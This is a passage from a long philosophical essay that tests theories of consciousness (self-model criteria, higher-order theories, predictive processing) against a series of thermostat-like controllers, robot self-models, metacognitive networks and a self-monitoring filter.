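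But the connection might lie entirely in the wiring. The designer has connected the command copy to the input marked u, so the controller does not have to identify which commands are its own. If somebody connected that input to a record of the other controller's commands, the same learning rule would estimate the other heater's strength equally well. To test whether the controller distinguishes its own commands from others, one could give it both records without labels. A controller that merely fitted an effect to each record would have two parameters but no representation of itself. One that changed its output to see which record changed with it, and then used only that record to plan, would have identified itself by its actions.

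The self-calibrating controller as described passes the rewiring test but has not been given the test with two records. Passing the rewiring test seems enough to make b a self-model in the sense that the five conditions require, since b represents part of the system as a cause and the system uses it that way. It is a very small self-model, with one property and one use. b can be "one more parameter" and still be a self-model, because any self-model that an engineer builds from numbers will consist of parameters.

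### A self made of interventions

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) defend in detail the idea that this kind of self-attribution matters for experience. In *Why is anything conscious?*, they argue that there is something it is like to be an organism once it has Bennett's first-order self, which separates what the organism caused from what it merely observed.

They illustrate the distinction with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat whenever it rained and at no other time. If he concludes that the raincoat causes the rain, he might force Alice to wear it to make it rain. His observations were accurate, but the raincoat is evidence of rain only when Alice chooses to put it on. The heating records could mislead in the same way, because high heater power always goes with cold weather, but turning the heater down would not warm the outdoors.

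Bennett's formal definition treats each episode as a set of statements that are true of it. A "causal identity" for the system is a set of statements that belongs to every episode in which the system intervened and to none in which it only observed. For example, a room might warm twice with the heater on, once by day and once by night, and a third time because of the sun. The statement "heater command on" holds only in the first two episodes, so it qualifies. "Heater command on and room warming" also qualifies, but it commits the system to more than it needs. The first-order self is the least committal set that qualifies, which here is the command alone.

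By this definition the on-off thermostat seems to have a candidate for a self, because its stored bit is on in every episode in which it heats and off when the sun warms the room. According to Bennett's second theorem, if a system can do better by responding differently to self-caused and observed episodes whose content is otherwise the same, its internal state must encode the difference. But the thermostat switches off at 20.5 °C whether the sun or its heater has warmed the room, so it does not use the bit to tell the two apart. The estimating controller does respond differently. If the room warms by 0.24 °C in six minutes, starting from 20 °C with the heater on, the controller keeps its estimate of the outside temperature at 5 °C. If the same rise happened with the heater off, it would raise the estimate to 25 °C and stop heating.

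Bennett and his co-authors would still deny that the estimating controller is conscious. *Why is anything conscious?* presumes that there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat, and it restricts consciousness to self-organising systems that need to adapt and for which some states are good and others bad. It places the housefly at the first stage of experience partly because the fly has to distinguish its own movement from that of its surroundings. Bennett and his co-authors say that a causal identity requires both enough internal vocabulary to express this distinction and an incentive to draw it, which in living things comes from natural selection. An engineer could satisfy the mathematics of Bennett's theorem by giving a heating controller a numerical penalty for every minute the room is cold, but the controller would still have no life to lose. This account therefore excludes the controller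 because it has no stake in the outcome. The causal tag does not exclude it, and the self-model criterion requires only a model with that tag.

The argument that a first-order self feels like something also depends on more than the theorem, which proves only that some internal state must carry the information about who caused what. Bennett and colleagues hold that organisms first divide the world into what attracts and what repels them, and that every later classification, such as "red" or "hunger", is built from those responses and so has a quality. Since the first-order self takes part in everything the organism does, they identify its quality with what it is like to be that organism. Someone who doubts that attraction and repulsion are felt can accept the proof and reject the conclusion.

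Bennett and colleagues place nematode worms at a stage with learning but no self, and therefore no experience, partly because starving worms search at random, whereas ants and bees return to food they have found before. Yet the same researchers say that a first-order self amounts to reafference, and *A primer on corollary discharges* lists nematodes among the animals in which such signals have been identified. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, according to *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a single interneuron (a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells) coordinates posture, sensation and movement. A defender could reasonably answer that a signal serving one reflex is not a self that accompanies everything the worm does. But a heating controller with only one kind of action would automatically meet that stricter standard.

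*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* makes the related proposal that feeling touch requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron, so that the command copy can act on the incoming signal. A bacterium that finds food by swimming does not qualify, because it has reafference but no separate sensors and effectors. If only the arrangement matters, the estimating controller qualifies, since it has a sensor, an output to the heater, and a calculation that combines the temperature reading with the command copy. This is not a counterexample to the proposal, which states a necessary condition, because meeting that condition does not show that the controller feels anything.

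### Robots that model their own bodies

Engineers have built machines with much richer self-models than a heater's. The best-known early example is a four-legged, starfish-like robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), the robot's program kept a set of candidate models of the body and alternated between two loops. One loop chose an action to help distinguish the candidates, and the robot carried it out. The other looked for models that best predicted the results of all the actions so far. If the robot's behaviour stopped matching its model, the program repeated the process to infer the damage, then used the revised model to learn a new way of moving, as it did after the robot lost a leg.

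The robot used the same logic as the self-testing controller. All three explanations of the cold room predict a fall of 0.73 °C if the heater stays on, so leaving it on can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ if the heater is switched off. The robot had to choose among far more possible experiments, and its candidate models differed in how the body was arranged, not just in one number.

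Later self-models covered more of the body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) observed that earlier self-models learned from data had predicted only selected features, such as the position of the end of an arm. Their model takes the robot's current state and any point in space and predicts whether the body occupies that point. In physical experiments it was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, which was enough for the robot to plan movements. It could also detect and locate damage. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) tested recovery by bending a component of a robot arm. The researchers retrained the self-model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new data points from the damaged arm, and its predictions came to match the bent shape.

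These robots weaken the complaint that a designer has written the self into the model, since much of what their models contain about the body comes from data. But even a detailed model of a body may leave out the environment the body acts in. A model that predicts which points an arm will occupy contains no cup on the table, and no effect of the arm on the cup, unless another part of the system adds them. The estimating controller's model of itself is much less detailed, but it does relate the controller to something outside. The controller can therefore pass the five conditions, while a detailed body model alone would fail the second, which requires the model to cover an environment beyond the sensor reading.

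### Two ways of grading a self-model

Because the five conditions treat a single coefficient and a whole-body simulation alike, a finer scale would be useful. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, offers a ladder with four steps:

- A self-free system tracks only its task and its needs.
- A proto-self adds private signals that calibrate the system's own body or equipment.
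- An episode-linked identity adds persistent identifiers that connect one episode with another.
- A narrative self-model adds summaries of the system's own states, abilities or history across episodes.

The integral controller is self-free. The self-calibrating controller has a proto-self, as long as it uses b only for immediate control. Borotschnig's proto-self does not store its calibration signals, but elsewhere he allows a running average that forgets old data over a limited period, and b could be such an average. If the controller also kept a record of its heater weakening every winter and used it to plan, it would be moving towards the top of the ladder. Planning alone does not move the planning controller in that direction, since it can compare tonight's schedules without any record of last winter.

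Borotschnig designed the ladder to grade the risk of access-like consciousness, in which information becomes available throughout a system for flexible use, and he does not offer a theory of phenomenal consciousness. He considers a private proto-self generally compatible with his safety constraints, which rule out, among other things, any representation of the system's own internal states as such. Bennett and colleagues think phenomenal consciousness begins at roughly this step, with the self that distinguishes its own interventions, and they believe that phenomenal consciousness without access is common. A controller at this step could therefore satisfy Borotschnig's constraints and still be phenomenally conscious on their account, so a low position on Borotschnig's ladder is not evidence that a device has no experience.

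A second proposal grades self-monitoring by where its standard comes from. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, begin with a thermometer, which responds to temperature but cannot detect that its reading is wrong and adjust what it does next. A thermostat does adjust what it does next, so they also require that the reference signal, against which the system compares its feedback, originate in the system. People choose a thermostat's set-point and design the rule that relates it to circumstances.

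Wu and Xiao trained pairs of software agents on a game in which each agent had to act correctly on both its own hidden state and its partner's. The agents could communicate only by sending one of six symbols or staying silent, and sending a symbol carried a small penalty. The symbols had no preassigned meanings. Each agent also received an echo of its last message, which the experimenters corrupted a quarter of the time during training. After training, a forced mismatch between an agent's message and its echo raised the probability that it would speak at the next step by 0.23. The researchers could decode the intended symbol from the agent's internal state with perfect accuracy, but the transmitted symbol with only 0.75 accuracy, so the agent was comparing the echo with the symbol it had intended to send.

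Wu and Xiao's controls resemble the test with two unlabelled command records. In one control, the feedback had the same statistics but came from a different round of the game, and the response to a mismatch almost disappeared. In another, both agents' messages arrived in random order without labels. Altering an agent's own message then raised its speaking by 0.24, while altering its partner's message raised it by 0.07. The agents had therefore learned to pick out their own messages without a slot marked "self". Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious or that they fully meet the requirements of any theory of consciousness.

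None of the heating controllers chooses its own set-point, so all of them fail the demand if the reference signal has to be the final goal. But the estimating controller also compares the measured temperature with a prediction that it calculates itself, using a rule a designer wrote. The self-calibrating controller learns part of that rule. Somebody specified 20 °C by six o'clock for the planning controller, but it works out the series of intermediate temperatures itself. Wu and Xiao's agents are similar, because the researchers chose the reward and the agents worked out the messages. What the agents generate is further from what the designer supplied, but the difference is one of degree.

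The origin of a reference signal also probably has little to do with experience. A shivering person did not choose her nervous system's target body temperature or design the rule that raises it during a fever, but she still feels cold.

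## Applying the higher-order theories

The self-testing controller can detect whether its heater warmed the room, but its model covers only the room, the heater and the weather, not the controller's own readings or estimates. According to higher-order theories, the self-knowledge that matters for consciousness is knowledge of one's own mental states.

These theories start from the transitivity principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains as the claim that a mental state is conscious only if whoever is in it is somehow aware of being in it. Much of the support for this comes from cases where people act on perceptions they are not aware of having. A driver deep in conversation may suddenly realise that she was not aware of the last few miles, though she must have seen the road to avoid crashing. People with blindsight, who have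 damage to the primary visual cortex and seem blind in part of their visual field, can guess accurately whether a pattern there is horizontal or vertical. A patient known as D.F. could only guess which way a slot was turned, yet she posted letters through it almost normally.

In each case a perception guided an action without being conscious. Higher-order theorists conclude that a conscious perception also requires a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of one of the system's own mental states. Some of their opponents reply that the perceptions were unconscious because they were unavailable to belief and thought, which is a separate matter from whether the system represented them. On either view, the on-off thermostat has only the kind of state that D.F. acted on without awareness, since its reading only operates a switch.

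Higher-order theorists also require that the awareness not depend on conscious inference, because someone might believe a psychiatrist who tells her that she wants to kill her boss and still not feel the desire.

### Thoughts, inner perceptions and reality monitoring

In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the higher-order representation is a thought, roughly "I am in mental state M". To have it, a system needs concepts of mental states and a way of referring to itself, and critics object that this would exclude many animals. The thought is usually unconscious, so it does not need a further thought about it, which avoids an infinite regress. Rosenthal rules out thoughts that arise from conscious inference but allows those that arise from unconscious inference. On his view, if a man unconsciously registers the spring in his step and unconsciously infers that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness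 becomes conscious. A machine can easily meet this condition, because a controller's calculations are not conscious inferences unless the controller is already conscious.

Peter Carruthers holds that a perception is conscious if it is available to cause a thought about that perception, whether or not it does. The system still needs the capacity to think about experiences.

Other theorists have compared the higher-order representation to a perception. David Armstrong and William Lycan proposed an inner sense that scans the outputs of the outer senses. This scanner needs no concepts, and it does not seem to need a representation of a self, as long as it belongs to the same system as the states it scans. Lycan has since abandoned the view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, he now thinks that attention to a first-order state is enough,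 and that attention selects a state without representing it. A thermostat with one sensor cannot do this because it has nothing to select from.

Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring seems to demand the least. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, in *Learning to be conscious*, connect it with the idea that consciousness involves "subpersonal metacognition", in which a part of the system, rather than the person as a whole, monitors the system's states. They think a system needs such a mechanism to tell genuine perception from imagery or hallucination. The mechanism could presumably work automatically, without a concept of experience or a thought containing "I". But it needs signals that might have come from either the outside world or the system itself. The planning controller generates imaginary temperatures whenever it compares schedules, but it never has to tell them from real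 ones, because its designer made it store the two separately.

### A model of the body and a model of the mind

Suppose the self-testing controller's sensor sticks at 20 °C. The measured change is now zero whether the heater command is on or off. The controller's equation fits these results only if the heater's strength is zero and the outside temperature is 20 °C, so the controller adopts those values. It can't represent that its reading is wrong, because its model has a term for the room's temperature but none for the reading.

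The controller therefore meets all five conditions of the self-model criterion but fails the transitivity principle. A device could also satisfy the principle but fail the criterion. For example, a wall thermometer with no connection to a heater could estimate how unreliable its readings were and average more of them when they became erratic. It would represent something about its own sensing, but not itself as an actor.

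The estimating controller's copy of its heater command is not a higher-order representation, even if the command is a simple sort of intention, because the copy enters the model only as a source of heat. Cleeremans and colleagues quote the psychologist Josef Perner's remark that metarepresentations "represent representations as representations", and the model does not treat the command as something with a meaning. The self-testing controller may detect that its command no longer has any effect, but it is then detecting a fault in a wire or a heater.

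In people, too, a model of the body may be separable from awareness of one's own mental states. Patients with somatoparaphrenia, a delusion that usually follows damage to the brain's right hemisphere, deny that a limb is theirs. Some describe pain in part of the body as if the pain were somebody else's. Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane argued that this counts against Rosenthal's theory, because such a patient seems to have a conscious pain without the thought that she herself is in pain. Rosenthal replied that she is still aware of the sensation as her own and is mistaken only about whose body part it is in. Lane and Liang answered that he had not explained why awareness of a sensation as one's own could not fail as well. If Rosenthal is right, someone can lose part of her body model and keep the self-reference that his theory requires.

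### Knowing that one is sensitive, and caring

In 2011 Cleeremans argued that a thermostat is not aware of temperature because it does not know that it is sensitive to temperature and does not care whether its surroundings are hot or cold. He held that experience consists of such self-knowledge and its emotional value, and that a system has to acquire both by learning.

Cleeremans illustrated the first reason with a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, the network had to produce "Roberto". Its inputs contained no information about nationality, but some of its internal units came to respond differently to the Italians and the English. Cleeremans describes the network as sensitive to nationality without knowing anything about nationality, or even that it represents it. The network cannot use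 this knowledge for any other purpose. A thermostat's sensitivity to cold is much simpler but has the same limitation.

Cleeremans thinks that even a thermostat that announced the temperature and its own decisions would certainly not be conscious, because the announcements would be an extra process attached to the same switching. In the simplest design, a faulty sensor would make the device both switch at the wrong time and announce the wrong temperature, so the announcement could never reveal the mistake. He therefore wants the process that redescribes a system's states to be independent of the causal chain that produces them.

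He makes the same point with hallucination. A network that has learned to recognise a 9 gives the same answer when it is shown a 9 as when somebody activates its inner units directly, without a 9 as input. It cannot distinguish the two cases, but a second network could if it had learned which inner patterns normally accompany which inputs.

The requirement to care is harder to apply. A thermostat acts as though it preferred 20 °C to 15 °C, but Cleeremans says that real preferences must emerge from learning. None of the six controllers meets this requirement, since even the self-calibrating one does not learn which temperature to aim for. An engineer could build one that did, by having it try different set-points and keep those that nobody then changed. Cleeremans says that learned preferences would take a thermostat some of the way towards consciousness, but he does not say how far.

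His case for this requirement rests partly on a conjecture. He concedes that one could imagine an agent that connected a patch of red with memories and emotional value yet experienced nothing. He calls this mere simulation and supposes that any real agent driven by motives it had developed itself would have experiences much like ours. Someone who doubts that a learned preference feels like anything will also doubt this conjecture.

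Requiring a history of learning raises another difficulty. If an engineer copied a trained controller's complete memory into a new controller, the two would work in the same way, although the new one had learned nothing. It is hard to see why only one of them should have experiences. Cleeremans could answer that the brain never stops learning, as he and his colleagues assume in later work, and that the copy would also continue to learn. But then consciousness would depend on the present ability to learn, and past learning would matter only as the usual way of acquiring the right structure.

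### Networks that bet on their own answers

Cleeremans and his co-workers built networks to show how a system might learn about its own knowledge. In one simulation, a first network with 7 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs learned to identify the digits 0 to 9 from the seven segments of a digital display. A second network received the activity of those 100 hidden units as input. It had 100 hidden units of its own and two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Its task was to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong.

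The researchers trained both networks together for 200 rounds and averaged the results of ten runs. The second network's learning rate was 0.1 in the "high awareness" condition and one ten-millionth in the "low awareness" condition. The first network improved steadily from chance (10%) until it got every digit right. In the high-awareness condition, the second network began well, fell to its own chance level of 50% at about round 40, and then improved along with the first. The low-awareness condition produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

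Cleeremans compares the low point to unconscious knowledge, because the system could already identify digits well above chance but could not bet on its answers. Given his assumptions, he interprets what follows as a shift towards conscious processing. He does not conclude that the networks had experiences, because he thought no artificial system of the time had learned about its representations through its own development or cared what happened to it.

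Some of the U shape would appear without any self-knowledge. When the first network is right 10% of the time, a bettor that always bets low is right 90% of the time. That bettor's score falls to 50% when the first network gets half the digits right. At the end of training, when every digit is right, a bettor that always bets high has a perfect score. The second network shows knowledge of individual answers only if it beats both fixed strategies. For example, when the first network is 70% accurate, the second network has to be right on more than 70% of its bets.

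The betting network also belonged to the same causal chain as the network it judged, so it was less independent than Cleeremans requires. In later models, he and his colleagues separated the two networks' processing and connected them through units that compared their signals. These models reproduced the relation between performance and betting in people with blindsight and in people learning an artificial grammar. This is better evidence that such monitoring can explain what people know about their own performance, but it is not direct evidence about experience. The networks reproduce the bets, and connecting bets with feelings requires a theory.

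### A filter that monitors its own sensor

The writer Sarah Constantin has turned a similar idea into a test of calibration. In her proposal, an agent consciously perceives a stimulus if its behaviour depends on both the stimulus and a hidden variable, the perception, which varies with how well the agent can respond to the stimulus. Such an agent can bet more when its perception is clear and act cautiously when it is not. A person with blindsight fails the test for stimuli in his blind field, because he usually expects to do no better than chance and is surprised by his success.

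Constantin denies that a thermostat is even slightly conscious, because it "does not represent its state; it is its state". If dust covered the sensor of an on-off thermostat and made its readings lag, the thermostat would still switch fully on or off. She accepts that language models may count as conscious of some things under the test, since they can sometimes make calibrated bets.

An engineer can try to build what the thermostat lacks with a filter, a procedure that combines a prediction with a noisy reading. Suppose that a controller predicts a room temperature of 19 °C with a variance (average squared error) of 1, and that its sensor reads 20 °C with a variance of 0.25. The standard linear filter, known as the Kalman filter, gives the reading a weight of

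1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

so the new estimate is 19.8 °C. The variance of that estimate is (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2, which is lower than the variance of either source alone.

The variance of 0.2 does not depend on the reading, although it looks like a measure of how accurate the temperature estimate is. If the sensor came loose and read 30 °C, the estimate would jump to 27.8 °C, but the variance would still be 0.2. An engineer could calculate every future variance before switching the device on. A filter of this kind therefore computes its variance from its designer's assumptions about the sensor and does not monitor its own performance.

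A noise-monitoring filter revises those assumptions. If they are right, the squared difference between prediction and reading should average 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Suppose it has averaged 5 over the last hundred readings. If the predictions are as good as before, the sensor's variance must now be 5 − 1 = 4. The filter therefore reduces the weight of each reading to 1/5 = 0.2. A reading of 20 °C then moves the estimate only from 19 to 19.2 °C, and the variance of the estimate rises to 0.8.

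The larger errors might have a different cause, such as people opening and closing a window. The sensor would then be as good as before, but the predictions would be worse, with a variance of 4.75, and the filter should give each reading a weight of 0.95. The two explanations call for opposite responses. The filter could distinguish them with a test comparable to switching the heater off to see what happens. It could take two readings a second apart, before the room has had time to change. If the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, the squared difference between them should average 8 for the bad sensor and 0.5 for the good one.

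With this addition, the filter seems to pass Constantin's test as she words it. The controller's behaviour depends on the temperature and on a stored variance that changes with how well it tracks the temperature. If an engineer altered the stored variance directly, the controller would give less weight to readings from an accurate sensor. But the addition is only a few lines of code, and many people would rather reject the test than accept that those lines create an experience.

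### What makes a representation higher-order

Higher-order theorists can deny that the noise-monitoring filter meets their condition, but they then have to say what counts as a higher-order representation. Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, argue that a complete theory should give an answer for any fully described physical system without relying on an observer's interpretation. They think higher-order theory does not yet do so. If y counted as a meta-representation of x whenever y = f(x), every layer of a neural network would be a meta-representation of the layer before it.

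A digital thermostat's sensor turns the temperature into a voltage, a chip turns the voltage into a number, and a comparison turns the number into "cold". By the loose definition, which counts any representation computed from another as higher-order, "cold" would be a third-order representation. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, point out that a function applied to the result of another function is just one longer function of the original input, so "cold" still represents the room's temperature.

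They also doubt that an estimate of confidence is enough, because ordinary image-recognition networks produce one with a simple formula that turns their outputs into probabilities. Building on Cleeremans's work, they propose that a meta-representation represents the process that produces a first-order representation. Cleeremans and colleagues explain a similar idea with three neurons. If neuron B responds to neuron A, B represents A's activity, but it takes a third neuron, C, to represent the relation between A and B.

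Kanai and colleagues tested whether a network could represent processes in this sense. They trained 600 small networks on each of many sets of images or sounds, such as pictures of aeroplanes or recordings of air conditioners. Each network learned to compress small patches of its data from 256 numbers to 16. A meta-network then received only the strengths of each network's connections and learned to compress those into 16 numbers. A simple classifier used these 16 numbers to identify correctly whether a network had learned from images or sounds in all 4,100 test cases, some of which came from sets that were not used to train the meta-network. The same method applied to the raw connection strengths was right half the time. The exact set was harder to identify: accuracy was 25.4%, compared with the researchers' chance level of 10%.

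The experiment shows that a network can represent the kind of processing another network does, independently of any particular input, but not that the brain contains anything similar. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that one brain region cannot directly access the connection strengths in another, though it might learn about them by comparing inputs with outputs. They also leave open the possibility that the first-order processes are enough for experience by themselves. Higher-order theories also require a subject to represent its own states, whereas the meta-network represented hundreds of other networks rather than a system it belonged to.

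The noise-monitoring filter has the opposite strengths. It represents its own controller's sensor, but very poorly. Under the 2025 proposal, the variance of its estimate (0.2 or 0.8) does not qualify, because it measures confidence. The variance of the sensor (0.25 or 4) has a different standing, because it describes how the sensor turns temperatures into readings, and that process produces a first-order representation. The self-calibrating controller's value for its heater strength also describes a process, but that process produces heat rather than a representation.

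As the proposal is worded, the filter has a meta-representation, which consists of one number. Kanai and colleagues want meta-representations to capture what is distinctive about a kind of processing, such as the difference between vision and hearing, and one number cannot do that. A controller with several sensors could store a noise level, a delay and a typical error for each, and compare the sensors by these values. This would be closer to what they describe, but the definition does not specify how much detail is enough.

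The filter fails Rosenthal's theory more clearly, because it has no concept of a reading and no way to refer to itself, so it cannot have the thought that it is in a certain state. It is a borderline case for an inner-perception theory. It scans the output of a sense, but it produces a summary of many readings rather than a detailed representation of the present one. It also does not perform reality monitoring, since every signal it handles comes from the sensor. If predictions and readings arrived on the same line, a controller could learn to tell them apart by their noise, since real readings fluctuate and predictions are smooth. It would then perform a very limited form of reality monitoring.

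### Rocks and readings

The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised an objection to all higher-order theories. Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a mental state make the mental state conscious? According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders usually reply that a rock is not a mental state, and the theories only explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not. They add that the target has to be in the head, but location can't be enough, since thinking about a blood vessel in one's own brain does not make the blood vessel conscious.

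The reply can be applied to a thermostat only if we already know whether a sensor reading is a mental state. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* describes the first-order states of higher-order thought theory as simple input-output rules, and any machine that discriminates between inputs has those. On that description, a thermostat's "cold" reading would be a possible target that a suitable monitor could make conscious. If the reading is instead more like a rock, no monitor could make it conscious, however sophisticated.

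Higher-order theorists cannot choose the second answer on the ground that a thermostat's reading doesn't feel like anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their theories define consciousness in terms of mental states, so they must not presuppose consciousness in saying what a mental state is. They also count a person's unconscious perceptions as mental, though these don't feel like anything either. They need an independent reason to deny that the reading is a mental state, perhaps that it does not combine with beliefs and desires. The argument that a monitored thermostat is not conscious would then depend mostly on that reason, which would come from a general theory of mind.

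The objection also raises the harder question of how a thought could give a perception a feel it did not have before. Rosenthal points to wine-tasting courses, where people learn new concepts and their experience of the wine changes. His critics answer that concepts such as "oaky" apply to the wine and not to the experience, so the example does not show that higher-order thoughts make the difference. Some higher-order theorists try to explain only the difference between conscious and unconscious states, and leave sensory qualities to a separate theory. On this more modest version, an engineer who added the right monitor to a thermostat would still have to show that the thermostat's reading had a sensory quality the device could become aware of.

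### A higher-order state with nothing to represent

If one state represents another, it can presumably misrepresent it. Someone might perceive red while having a higher-order thought that she is seeing green. If her experience is reddish, the thought seems to have no effect on what it is like. If it is greenish, the perception seems to have no effect. In the extreme case, someone has a higher-order thought with no perception at all.

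Farrell (2017) sets out the resulting argument in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*. Suppose a woman's higher-order state represents her as having a migraine she does not have.

1. On the theory, the migraine is conscious, although she is not in that state.
2. If the migraine is conscious, there is something it is like for her to have it.
3. If there is something it is like for her to have it, the feel of a migraine is occurring.
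4. The feel of a migraine occurs only if she has a migraine.

It follows that she both has and does not have a migraine. Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg can avoid this contradiction by rejecting the fourth step. In their view, the feel of a migraine occurs when someone represents herself as having one, which she can do without having a migraine. Ned Block, who pressed the objection, regards this as an abuse of the phrase "what it is like". Farrell agrees that the reply fails, because it gives the phrase a new meaning and so answers a different argument.

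The new meaning would make it too easy to settle whether a device has experience. If "the reading feels cold to the controller" meant only that the controller represents itself as having a cold reading, an engineer could make it true by building that representation. This would leave open whether the cold felt like anything to the controller, in Nagel's sense.

Rocco Gennaro, by contrast, denies that a higher-order thought without a matching target produces any experience. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, similarly distinguishes theories in which the first-order and higher-order contents belong to one mental state from those in which the higher-order state alone determines what the experience is like.

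These versions disagree about which parts of a heating controller matter to whether it is conscious. Suppose that a controller could have Rosenthal's kind of thought, and that an engineer unplugged its sensor while the thought "I am sensing cold" remained. For Gennaro the experience would stop, because the thought would no longer have a cold reading to match, while for Rosenthal and Weisberg it would continue unchanged. On Rosenthal and Weisberg's version, sensitivity to temperature is not part of what would make a thermostat conscious, so improving its sensor or heater would bring it no closer to consciousness.

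## Applying the theories of a predicted self

Sensing and controlling temperature matter far more to theories based on prediction than to Rosenthal's, which requires thoughts about mental states. On several of the predictive theories, having a self begins with keeping one's own body in working order, and a steady body temperature is a standard example. A thermostat therefore starts out closer to meeting their requirements than Rosenthal's.

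### Two ways to remove an error

Anil Seth's *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015) explains the theory of predictive processing. A brain has no direct access to the things around it, only to the signals they cause. It uses a generative model to predict those signals and compares the prediction with what arrives. The difference is the prediction error. The brain then changes something to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. This happens at many levels at once, with each level predicting the activity of the level below and receiving prediction errors from it.

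The estimating controller can reduce its prediction error in two ways. If it predicts a reading of 20 °C but its sensor reads 19 °C, it could lower its estimate of the outside temperature so that its next prediction is closer, or it could keep the prediction and heat the room until the reading matches. Seth calls the revision perceptual inference and the action active inference, though other writers use "active inference" for the whole process. An action can also collect evidence, as in Seth's example of the four-legged robot that tested candidate models of its own body.

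Whether a system revises its model or acts depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance and sets how much weight an error gets. A simple version of the quantity to minimise is

F = ½ [π_s (y − μ)² + π_p (μ − 20)²]

where y is the sensor reading, μ is the estimate of the room's temperature, and 20 °C is what the device expects in advance. The weights π_s and π_p are the precisions of the reading and of the expectation. The estimate that minimises F is the weighted average

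μ = (π_s y + 20 π_p) / (π_s + π_p)

Suppose the reading is 18 °C and π_s is 1. If π_p is also 1, the best estimate is 19 °C, halfway between the reading and the expected 20 °C, and adopting it reduces F from 2 to 1. If π_p is 99, the best estimate is 19.98 °C, and adopting it reduces F only from 2 to 1.98. Reducing F much further requires heating the room, and F reaches zero at 20 °C. According to Seth, bodily movement depends on the same imbalance. The brain has to briefly give its sensory errors a low weight, or it would revise the prediction that the arm is moving instead of moving the arm.

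### The set-point as a stubborn prediction

A set-point can then be read as a prediction so precise that evidence barely changes it. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes reflexes similarly, as actions that bring about the observations a prior belief specifies. Set-points can also vary. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) discusses a model of the nervous system in which a higher level sets the expected value and precision for the reflexes below it. This would explain why body temperature follows a daily rhythm. A programmable thermostat does something similar when its clock lowers the target from 20 °C to 16 °C at bedtime.

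On this reading, the on-off thermostat has an expectation (19.5 to 20.5 °C), detects departures from it, and acts to remove them. But it only acts, and never revises an estimate in response to evidence. As with the Watt governor, an observer can describe a device as predicting when it contains no prediction. The integral controller does revise a stored value, though that value is also part of its command to the heater. The estimating controller is the simplest of the six that clearly does both things Seth describes.

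Corcoran and colleagues use "perception" for any updating of internal states in response to outside influences, which they note need not involve conscious experience. The estimating controller can therefore meet their definition without perceiving anything in the ordinary sense.

### Predicting one's own body

Seth traces predictive processing to Ashby's work on control rather than to the older idea that perception is inference. On this view, an organism's most basic task is to keep its own condition within limits, and it perceives the world in order to do this. The most important predictions therefore concern interoception, the perception of the body from within. Seth explains emotion as inference about signals from inside the body, and the feeling of owning a body as the result of combining those signals with signals from outside.

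Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, call the process behind the bodily self "instrumental interoceptive inference". The nervous system predicts how its internal adjustments will change what it senses of the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body intact. They apply this to two features of experience: one's own body does not usually feel like an object among others, and the sense of being a self is stable over time. In *Infer yourself* (2016), Seth objects to explaining consciousness only through the choice of bodily movements, because that leaves out interoception.

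On this account, a thermostat would have to regulate something its own survival depends on. An ordinary thermostat regulates the room's temperature for the people in it, and works as well at 5 °C as at 20 °C. An engineer could build one that fits the account better by giving it a battery that it has to keep charged.

Suppose a second device loses 2% of its full charge every hour, and a charger adds 10% an hour. The device connects the charger at 40% and disconnects it at 60%. Charging takes 20/(10 − 2) = 2.5 hours, and falling back to 40% takes 10 hours. If the charge reaches zero, the device stops working. The device now senses its own condition, and its actions keep it working.

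The rule is still the thermostat's rule with different numbers. If somebody moved the wires from the battery to a water tank, the controller would keep switching at 40% and 60%. So if the battery affects whether the device has a self, it does so because of what the controller is connected to, not how the controller processes its readings. The device also doesn't meet Seth and Tsakiris's account, because it predicts nothing.

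A better device could store the rule

predicted hourly change in charge = 10c − d

where c is 1 when the charger is connected and 0 when it is not, and d is the device's own consumption. Let d be 2 in normal operation and 0.5 in a sleep mode. When the charger loses power, the device uses the rule to predict how long its charge will last in its present mode, and it goes to sleep if the answer is under 24 hours. At 40% in normal operation the answer is 20 hours, so it goes to sleep. In sleep mode the charge can last 80 hours, which is enough for a 30-hour power cut. If the charge then falls by 1% an hour instead of 0.5%, the device has made an error about its own body. The battery may be ageing, and the device can raise its stored value for d. This is an estimating controller turned inwards, and it is the simplest device that satisfies the account as worded, unless "body" has to mean a living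 one.

There are reasons to require that the predicted self be a living one. A device with a flat battery can work again after years once recharged, whereas an animal whose body stays outside its survivable range for long dies and cannot be revived. An engineer could make a flat battery more damaging by storing d, which holds everything the device has learned about itself, in memory that is erased when the power fails. But it would be strange if changing the memory chip could give the device feelings.

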